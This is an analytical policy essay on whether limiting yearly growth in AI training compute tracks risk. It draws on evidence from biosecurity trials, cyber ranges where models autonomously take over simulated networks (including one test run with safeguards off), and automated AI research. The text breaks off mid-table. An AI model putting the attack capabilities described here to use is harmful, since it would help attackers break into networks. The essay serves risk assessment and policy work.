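In a contest, success depends on the difference between two sides. Chess players express it in Elo ratings, where a player who is d points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a win counting as one and a draw as a half. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AI players for a board game on boards of seven sizes. Between random and perfect play, their ratings rose by about 500 points with every tenfold increase in training compute.

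Against an opponent who doesn't improve, a player who starts 750 points behind scores 1%. Three tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 19%, 81% and 99%. The rating rises by the same amount each time, but the middle step adds 62 percentage points to the score and the other two add 18 each. This corresponds to a steepness of s = 2.9 in the logistic formula for a single task, close to the invented value of 3 in the example there. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also fitted a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute. Its agents acted alone, and the researchers compared their results in simulated matches.

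The mechanism applies wherever a fixed defence stops nearly all attacks below a certain level of skill and few above it. But nobody has shown that the board-game figure of 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute also holds for attackers against defenders on a computer network.

### What flattens the curve

AI may not make the hardest step of an attack any easier. Imagine an attack with four steps that each succeed half the time and a fifth, involving scarce materials, that succeeds 2% of the time. If AI raises the first four to 95%, overall success grows 13-fold, from 0.13% to 1.6%, but no further progress on those steps can raise it above 2%. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the most difficult step limits attackers most. But if a later advance raised the fifth step's success rate to 50%, overall success would rise from 1.6% to 41%, because the other four steps would already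 be likely to succeed.

Risk also rises less with AI capability when attackers already have another easy way to succeed. In Anterola and colleagues' model, an attacker can break into a network by either tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If these succeed with probabilities a and b, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose AI raises b from 10% to 60%. If tricking an employee already works 80% of the time, the attacker's overall chance of getting in rises only from 82% to 92%. If it works 10% of the time, the overall chance rises from 19% to 64%.

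When defenders can use the same models as attackers, a rise in capability matters only to the extent that it changes the gap between them. Suppose defenders reach each level of skill one year after attackers, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 500 points, as Jones found. If effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, attackers are always 350 points ahead and win 88% of contests. At 0.2 orders a year, they are 100 points ahead and win 64%. The lead depends on the yearly growth and the delay, not on the size of the models. For harms of this kind, a constant growth allowance would therefore keep the danger constant at every scale, which is a better argument for it than most its supporters have given.

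The argument holds only if the delay stays the same, though. Defenders can install a software patch much sooner than they can build up stocks of a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive research can help either attackers or defenders, and mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attack and defence growing together. In this model, reversible harm stays within bounds only if active defence keeps pace with attack. A fixed amount of prevention reduces the danger of irreversible harm by a constant factor, but the danger still grows without limit as attackers improve. Only making the harmful action impossible removes the danger at every level of capability.

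The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no sudden effects from AI at any level of capability, mainly because adoption is slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that companies must develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before those effects appear. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do.

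This argument is convincing for harms that require widespread use, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for an attack that one small group could carry out, because a criminal gang doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that they could be wrong about self-improving AI and that it might bring some discontinuities, so they want early warning systems for it.

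The curve also flattens well past a threshold. In the 30-step example, raising per-step reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 takes success from 74% to 97%, and any later improvement can add at most three points. Expected harm can still keep rising after that, because the damage from each success may have no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about misaligned AI, which might misbehave as rarely as before but do more harm each time because it is more capable.

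### Many thresholds at once

Even if each dangerous ability has a steep curve, a supporter of the constant allowance can reply that there are many such abilities, with thresholds at different levels of compute. As one curve levels off, another begins to rise, so the total could be close to a straight line. Such an average was misleading for benchmarks because the reader cared about one particular task, but a growth limit concerns total risk, so the sum is the right measure here.

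The history of computer chess fits this reply. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs could match some human players by 1957 at the latest, but the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. Machines therefore took about half a century to overtake the whole range of players, although a single champion may go from winning to losing within a few years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no very large jumps in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018.

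How well the smoothing works depends on the distance between thresholds. Let every threshold add the same amount of risk along a logistic curve with s = 3, and space them evenly:

| Distance between thresholds | Steepest slope of total risk compared with the gentlest |
|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.08 times |
| 2 orders | 2.8 times |
| 3 orders | 11.5 times |

When the thresholds are one order apart, the total is so close to a straight line that its shape gives no reason to object to a constant allowance. When they are three orders apart, they barely overlap, and a constant allowance is either far too loose near each threshold or far too strict between them. With gentler curves, the total stays nearly straight at wider gaps. Thresholds three orders apart with s = 1 give the same line as thresholds one order apart with s = 3.

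Even spacing is a stronger assumption than it sounds. If ten thresholds fall at random over ten tenfold steps, on average three or four steps contain none and two or three contain at least two. The actual risk would then vary from step to step, even though the expected risk is the same for each.

There are also reasons to expect thresholds to cluster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) considers the possibility that one capability opens up several routes to harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tied their estimates of the chances of success at different stages of a cyberattack to benchmark scores, partly because the same underlying ability helps at several stages. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a suggestion by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,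 that offensive cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If several harms depend on this kind of general ability, their thresholds could lie close together. Suppose six of ten equal thresholds fall within one tenfold step and the other four are scattered over the remaining nine steps. The step with six thresholds then adds about 13 times as much risk as the average of the others.

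Physical obstacles can limit how much harm a gain in capability leads to. An attack on software may require only a computer, while a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work, so the same gain in general ability won't necessarily make both possible at once.

The smoothing also fails if one harm is much larger than the rest. In Righetti's estimates, AI help with laboratory work and planning raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses, the figure rises to 50,000. Virus discovery therefore adds three times as many expected deaths as the other two abilities together. If the difference between harms is even greater, adding more small thresholds hardly helps. It would take fifty thresholds worth 0.1 percentage points each to match one worth five.

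Part of the apparent smoothness can come from how people define a severe harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two AI safety laws, set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Counting events above that threshold gives an attack that kills 60 people the same weight as one that kills a million. Weighting events by their damage would make the line look much less straight.

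The averaging argument is therefore fragile for the three thresholds in biology, cyber offence and AI research. If they were equally serious and evenly spaced over the five orders of magnitude from 10²⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, with s = 3, the steepest stretch between them would be only about twice as steep as the gentlest, and a constant allowance would be a reasonable compromise. A constant allowance would not be reasonable if two of the thresholds coincided, or if one was ten times as serious as the others.

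## Evidence from biology and cyber offence

Researchers have measured more of the steps between capability and harm in biology and cyber offence than in other domains. In both, AI models' test scores have jumped since early 2025. There is much less evidence that harm has jumped too, although in biology the risk could have jumped without showing up in recorded events. To tell whether the jumps in test scores contradict the assumption that equal multiples of training compute add equal amounts of risk, researchers would need to know how much more compute the later models took, which developers rarely publish.

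### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, mainly about why a procedure has gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialities.

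The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Scores for different models may also cover different questions, and the Beam results cover only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. The date at which AI reached expert level also depends on the test used. On ProtocolQA, which also deals with faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI's much later GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44%, against 54% for experts.

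*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners at the laboratory bench. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to have access to the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

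The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, forecast in a companion survey | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

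The difference in the main outcome is far from statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants on the assumption that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

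A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. So the models probably helped a little, but an effect as large as fivefold looks very unlikely, at least for untrained users of mid-2025 models.

The help was also clearest on a task that most people could do without it. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, but the models often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, and few people in either group completed it. Overall success may stay low until a later model gets cloning right, as with the attack in the previous section, where AI did not make the hardest step easier. One trial with models from a single summer can't show whether overall success will stay flat or soon rise.

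The trial may also have understated what the 2025 models could do for a skilled user. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, so low use can't fully explain the result. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

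### What experts made of the scores

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but o3 already matched such a team when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

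The fivefold increase comes from comparing only two points, one without the capability and one with it, so it could reflect either a threshold at expert level or a steady rise towards that level.

The forecasters were estimating what the risk would be in 2028 if AI passed the test in early 2026. To someone who had expected this after 2030, such an early pass would mean that AI was progressing much faster in general, which is a reason to raise the estimate whatever the test measures. The extra 1.2 percentage points therefore reflect more than the risk added by a better VCT score.

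People misjudged AI in opposite directions in the two studies. They expected it to reach expert-level test scores years later than it did, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. A growth limit tightened on the basis of such forecasts would include errors about both when models acquire knowledge and how much that knowledge helps a beginner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after learning the trial's results. They also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. If risk grows as a fixed power of the effect on novices, a 1.4-fold effect would raise it by about 16%, and a 2.6-fold effect by about half. Both increases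 are much smaller than the fivefold increase that experts had linked to the VCT.

Much of the risk also depends on safeguards outside the training run. In another scenario of the 2025 study, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert puts the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate falls to 0.4% if AI companies prevent users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline, without any change in training compute.

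### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic sets a higher threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons than for help with known kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

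Anthropic uses these judgements to choose its safeguards, but they do not measure how much risk lies on either side of a threshold. If Righetti's estimates are even roughly right, the larger increase in risk may still be ahead, since Righetti attributes three times as many expected deaths to the discovery of new viruses as to help with laboratory work and planning. A growth allowance tolerable at the first threshold may therefore be too large at the second.

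Actual epidemics won't show for a long time whether the probability of disaster has changed. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of three years without one is 99.1%. If it is 1.5% a year, the chance is 95.6%. Three years without one would therefore hardly favour either figure. The evidence from biology is therefore limited to a clear jump in scores on one knowledge test and at most a modest effect on what novices achieved in 2025.

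### Simulated attacks on company networks

Tests of cyber offence can be more realistic, because a cyber attack takes place entirely on computers. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and tries to take it over completely.

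In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for that model and its closest predecessor. Those for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's rival model, come from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), The Decoder and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview:

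| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2, in a later report 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not reported | 6 |

The average rose by six steps while completions went from none to three. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to success rates of about 22% and 46%. Both models finished less often than that, so some steps are probably harder than the rest, though with only ten attempts the results could owe a lot to luck. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. The first completions are therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in underlying skill, since the completion rate on a long task can rise steeply when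 a model gets slightly more reliable at each step.

AISI's collection of shorter tasks provides better evidence that progress sped up. The institute measures the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, managed tasks of 16 minutes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the length would have reached roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take humans eight hours or more, on every attempt. That is clearly above the trend, but it is unclear how far above because AISI had no harder tasks in the collection.

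Some of the capability comes from the compute used to run a model, which a training limit doesn't cover. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that amount. On the shorter tasks AISI allowed only 2.5 million, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Two attackers with the same model may therefore have quite different abilities if one can pay for much longer runs.

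AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

### The harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes, a security company helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors succeeded in every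 run that finished:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Capability on this test rose in a nearly vertical step. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain difficult for models for much longer. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

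Three features of the test weaken the result somewhat. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what the public can do with the released model. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in the same range, so the absence of a security team doesn't explain the gap between the models.

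Once a model always succeeds, its success rate can't improve, but the attack can still get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much, so someone with a fixed budget could make two and a half times as many attempts. Harm, calculated as attempts times chance of success times damage, can therefore keep rising after the test score has levelled off.

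General measures of capability moved much less. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Epoch AI's index put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. If ten points multiply the odds of success by nine, as in the earlier example, four points multiply them by only 2.4, whereas going from 20% to 76% requires about a 13-fold increase. Either cyber ability improved much more than general ability, or success on this range rises unusually steeply with ability. Either way, a regulator who watched only the index would have seen only a slight improvement.

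The same two models look less far apart on real products. The security company Irregular gave them 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solves 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 34, or 38% against 15%. The pattern across difficulty levels is uneven:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
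| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But in a separate set of exercises, its success rate at evasion hardly changed (52% against 51%). If an attack on a defended network depends on avoiding detection, poor evasion could limit overall success even as the other steps improve. Zero Energy would not reveal this limit because nobody was watching for the attacker.

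The evidence on the best-defended systems is mixed. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical and later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at that level. Irregular, which tested only the earlier Astra model, found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. "Hardened" covers a wide range of defences, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by that word, even after testing.

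### From benchmark scores to expected damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tried to turn cyber test scores into expected damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, the researchers estimated yearly losses with little or no AI. They then estimated how the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage would change if AI could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They compared the best AI of autumn 2025 with a hypothetical model that solved the hardest tasks.

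The autumn 2025 level raised expected losses in seven of the nine cases, and the hypothetical model raised them further. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from the larger number of attackers, and in others from the damage per attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern for one step of an attack. Experts thought that the models of the time helped a little and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would help meaningfully.

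Nine human experts estimated only one of the nine cases, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The estimates for the other eight came from a language model playing five different experts. In the ransomware case, which both groups estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. The simulated experts' written reasons often mention narrow bottlenecks and say that much more powerful attacks would be possible once AI gets past them. This fits the idea of a threshold, but it is still a language model's opinion.

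The human estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the hardest task AI could solve, and more sharply on BountyBench than on Cybench. Because the tasks are only ranked by difficulty, their spacing on the horizontal axis is arbitrary. A steep rise between two neighbouring tasks may mean that harm increases sharply, or only that the second task is much harder. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the shape of the curve is no more reliable than its height for setting a growth limit.

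Any such model is also hard to check against real losses. Anterola and colleagues asked which release conditions would keep the extra damage from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, and tried baseline losses from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion limit is 1% of the lower baseline and 0.1% of the higher. Nobody will find an increase that small in the yearly totals when estimates of the baseline differ by a factor of ten.

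### Attacks, repairs and proofs

Records of real attacks lag well behind the test results. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in the kernel within a month. Experts had still seen no matching increase in exploitation, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

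Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Their tools gave them more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new abilities. The total number of attacks may not have risen either, since existing criminals may have changed their methods. So there is some evidence of growing harm, but none yet of a jump as abrupt as the one on the cyber ranges.

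The delay may be temporary. The NCSC attributes much of the recent activity to cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and to illegal resale of access to closed ones. In 2025 open models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months on AISI's cyber tests. AISI later found smaller gaps, but that was before the jump with Mythos Preview. Even with a gap of six months, open models would not match Mythos Preview until October 2026 or GPT-6 Astra until spring 2027. Low harm so far is therefore weak evidence that the capability is harmless.

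Defenders can use the time only if they work fast enough. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview partly to give them a head start, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched that model within a month. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company may learn of a flaw within minutes and still need weeks to repair it without interrupting its business. In the contest described in the previous section, faster discovery helps the defender only if repair speeds up too.

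Formal verification could give a more lasting advantage. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, in a form a computer can check. In October 2026 Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude had written such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take so long that experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

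A proof that a certain flaw is absent holds however capable the attacker is, so it can limit how much risk rises as models improve in a way that patching known flaws cannot. But each proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples rules out memory errors in test programs that run one task at a time, and only for inputs up to a set size. That proof would not stop an attacker who finds a valid password. When AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

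### The missing compute figures

To find out whether these jumps make some doublings of compute more dangerous than others, one has to know how many doublings lie between the models. Take GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. Suppose that Sol's true rate was 20%, which a dozen failures in a row would not rule out. If Astra had k times as much effective compute, the steepness of the logistic curve is

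s = [ln(0.76/0.24) − ln(0.20/0.80)] / log₁₀ k ≈ 2.54 / log₁₀ k.

With ten times the compute, s would be about 2.5, close to the value of 3 in the earlier examples, and the danger would be spread over more than two tenfold steps. With only twice the compute, s would be about 8.4, and success would climb from 5% to 95% within a fivefold increase. A constant allowance would then treat one dangerous doubling like many harmless ones. Both values of s are cautious, because the true success rates may have been further apart.

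Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The New York Times puts GPT-6 Astra's training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, but there is no comparable figure for Sol. In mid-2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra used about twice as much, but Grok 4 comes from another company with different methods, so this ratio can't replace the one between Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the compute used for either.

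*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It raises the possibility that Anthropic may simply have taken a bigger step than usual, which fits leaked information about a new class of models larger than Opus. Compute and algorithmic progress together raise effective compute by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, which multiplies it by 1.5 in two months and by 5.4 in eight. If Anthropic fit eight months of growth into two, capability would jump over time but still rise at its usual rate per doubling of effective compute. This explanation works less well for the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version, because revising an existing model probably took much less compute than the original training.

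Published estimates of training compute can create a false relationship between compute and capability. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and some other models from benchmark scores, so a plot of capability against these estimates partly compares test scores with test scores.

In biology there is no pair of models to compare, because participants in the novice trial could switch between several. However, o3 outscored the virologists on the VCT with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so a regulator who tracked only pretraining would have had no reason to look more closely at o3.

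If OpenAI and Anthropic confidentially told AISI the effective compute of each model it tests, the institute could estimate how steeply performance rises with compute on every cyber range it has built. This would fill the gap in the evidence on cyber offence without developers having to publish their compute figures.

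## Automated AI research as a threshold

A model that helps people make a virus or break into a network increases the harm they can do with today's AI, while one that can do AI research also brings better models sooner. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so the faster research goes, the less a limit on training compute limits capability.

The estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for algorithmic progress dates from a time when people did nearly all the research. If AI raises that pace, a growth allowance of 0.2 orders a year has these effects:

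| Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth of effective compute if the limit covers raw operations | Yearly change in the largest run if the limit covers effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 4-fold | −37% |
| Twice as fast | 10-fold | −75% |
| Five times as fast | 160-fold | −98% |

At twice the estimated pace, effective compute would grow by 1.0 order of magnitude a year under the raw limit, almost as much as the 1.1 orders that developers achieved with no limit. The time between two dangerous-capability thresholds one order apart would fall from 20 months to 12.

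A limit on effective compute would still constrain capability, but the largest permitted training run would have to shrink faster and faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that rapid software progress would soon make compute-based measures out of date for the leading developers. Regulators would then have to follow these companies' research and test the models the companies use internally.

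### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose that a research project takes a year. AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The human part still takes 1 − f years and the AI part takes f/s years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program speeds up overall when only part of it runs faster.

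| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 |

If AI does nine tenths of the work 20 times as fast as people would, the tenth left to people takes more than two thirds of the total time, and the overall speed-up is 6.9. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 10. Automating the last tenth at the original 20-fold speed would raise it to 20, a larger increase than automating the first nine tenths produced. This is the best reason to expect something like a threshold close to full automation, because a few tasks can hold back the whole process until AI learns to do them.

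In the formula, research is a fixed list of tasks that people and AI do one after another, but real laboratories change the list. When programming takes less effort, they write programs nobody would have bothered with before, so the amount of work AI does can grow much faster than useful research.

### When progress feeds itself

A laboratory that works ten times as fast will keep getting faster only if AI researchers improve more quickly than the remaining problems get harder. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be software capacity, roughly the amount of AI work those chips can do, and let Q be all the research effort so far. If A doubles r times whenever Q doubles, A grows in proportion to Q^r.

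To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But software capacity has doubled in the meantime, so twice as much AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones go like this:

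| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 132 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 17 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 days |

With r = 3, software capacity would double infinitely many times within 81 days. Physical limits would lower r before then, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability. Automation would still carry risk if r were below 1. With r = 0.7, software capacity would still grow about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to present progress from software and hardware together.

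The evidence on r comes mostly from before AI could do research. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise the figure for language models to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out improvements made after training and abilities that older models lacked. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a lower range, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year.

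The image-recognition estimate has a serious weakness: it measures research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and ignores the growth in their computing power. If labour and compute contributed equally and grew at the same rate, but only labour grows from then on, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count compute as a research input and get a value of about 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They also drop the assumption that AI already does all the research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

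(algorithmic efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each response compares percentage changes. The estimate for the last one, based on data on models' training compute and scores, is that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point improvement in the model raises research productivity by at least that much.

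One rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineers don't speed up all of research by the same factor.

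An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If nearly all the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain over that stretch was 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold, the same assumption gives 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) likewise said that none of the reasons to expect acceleration to fizzle out is backed by overwhelming evidence.

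### Experiments that need chips

The main reply to predictions of an explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute that no amount of AI labour can replace. Economists express how easily one input can replace another as an elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple formula with equal weights, research output is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and σ = 1 gives the square root of L × E. With E fixed, more labour has these effects:

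| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
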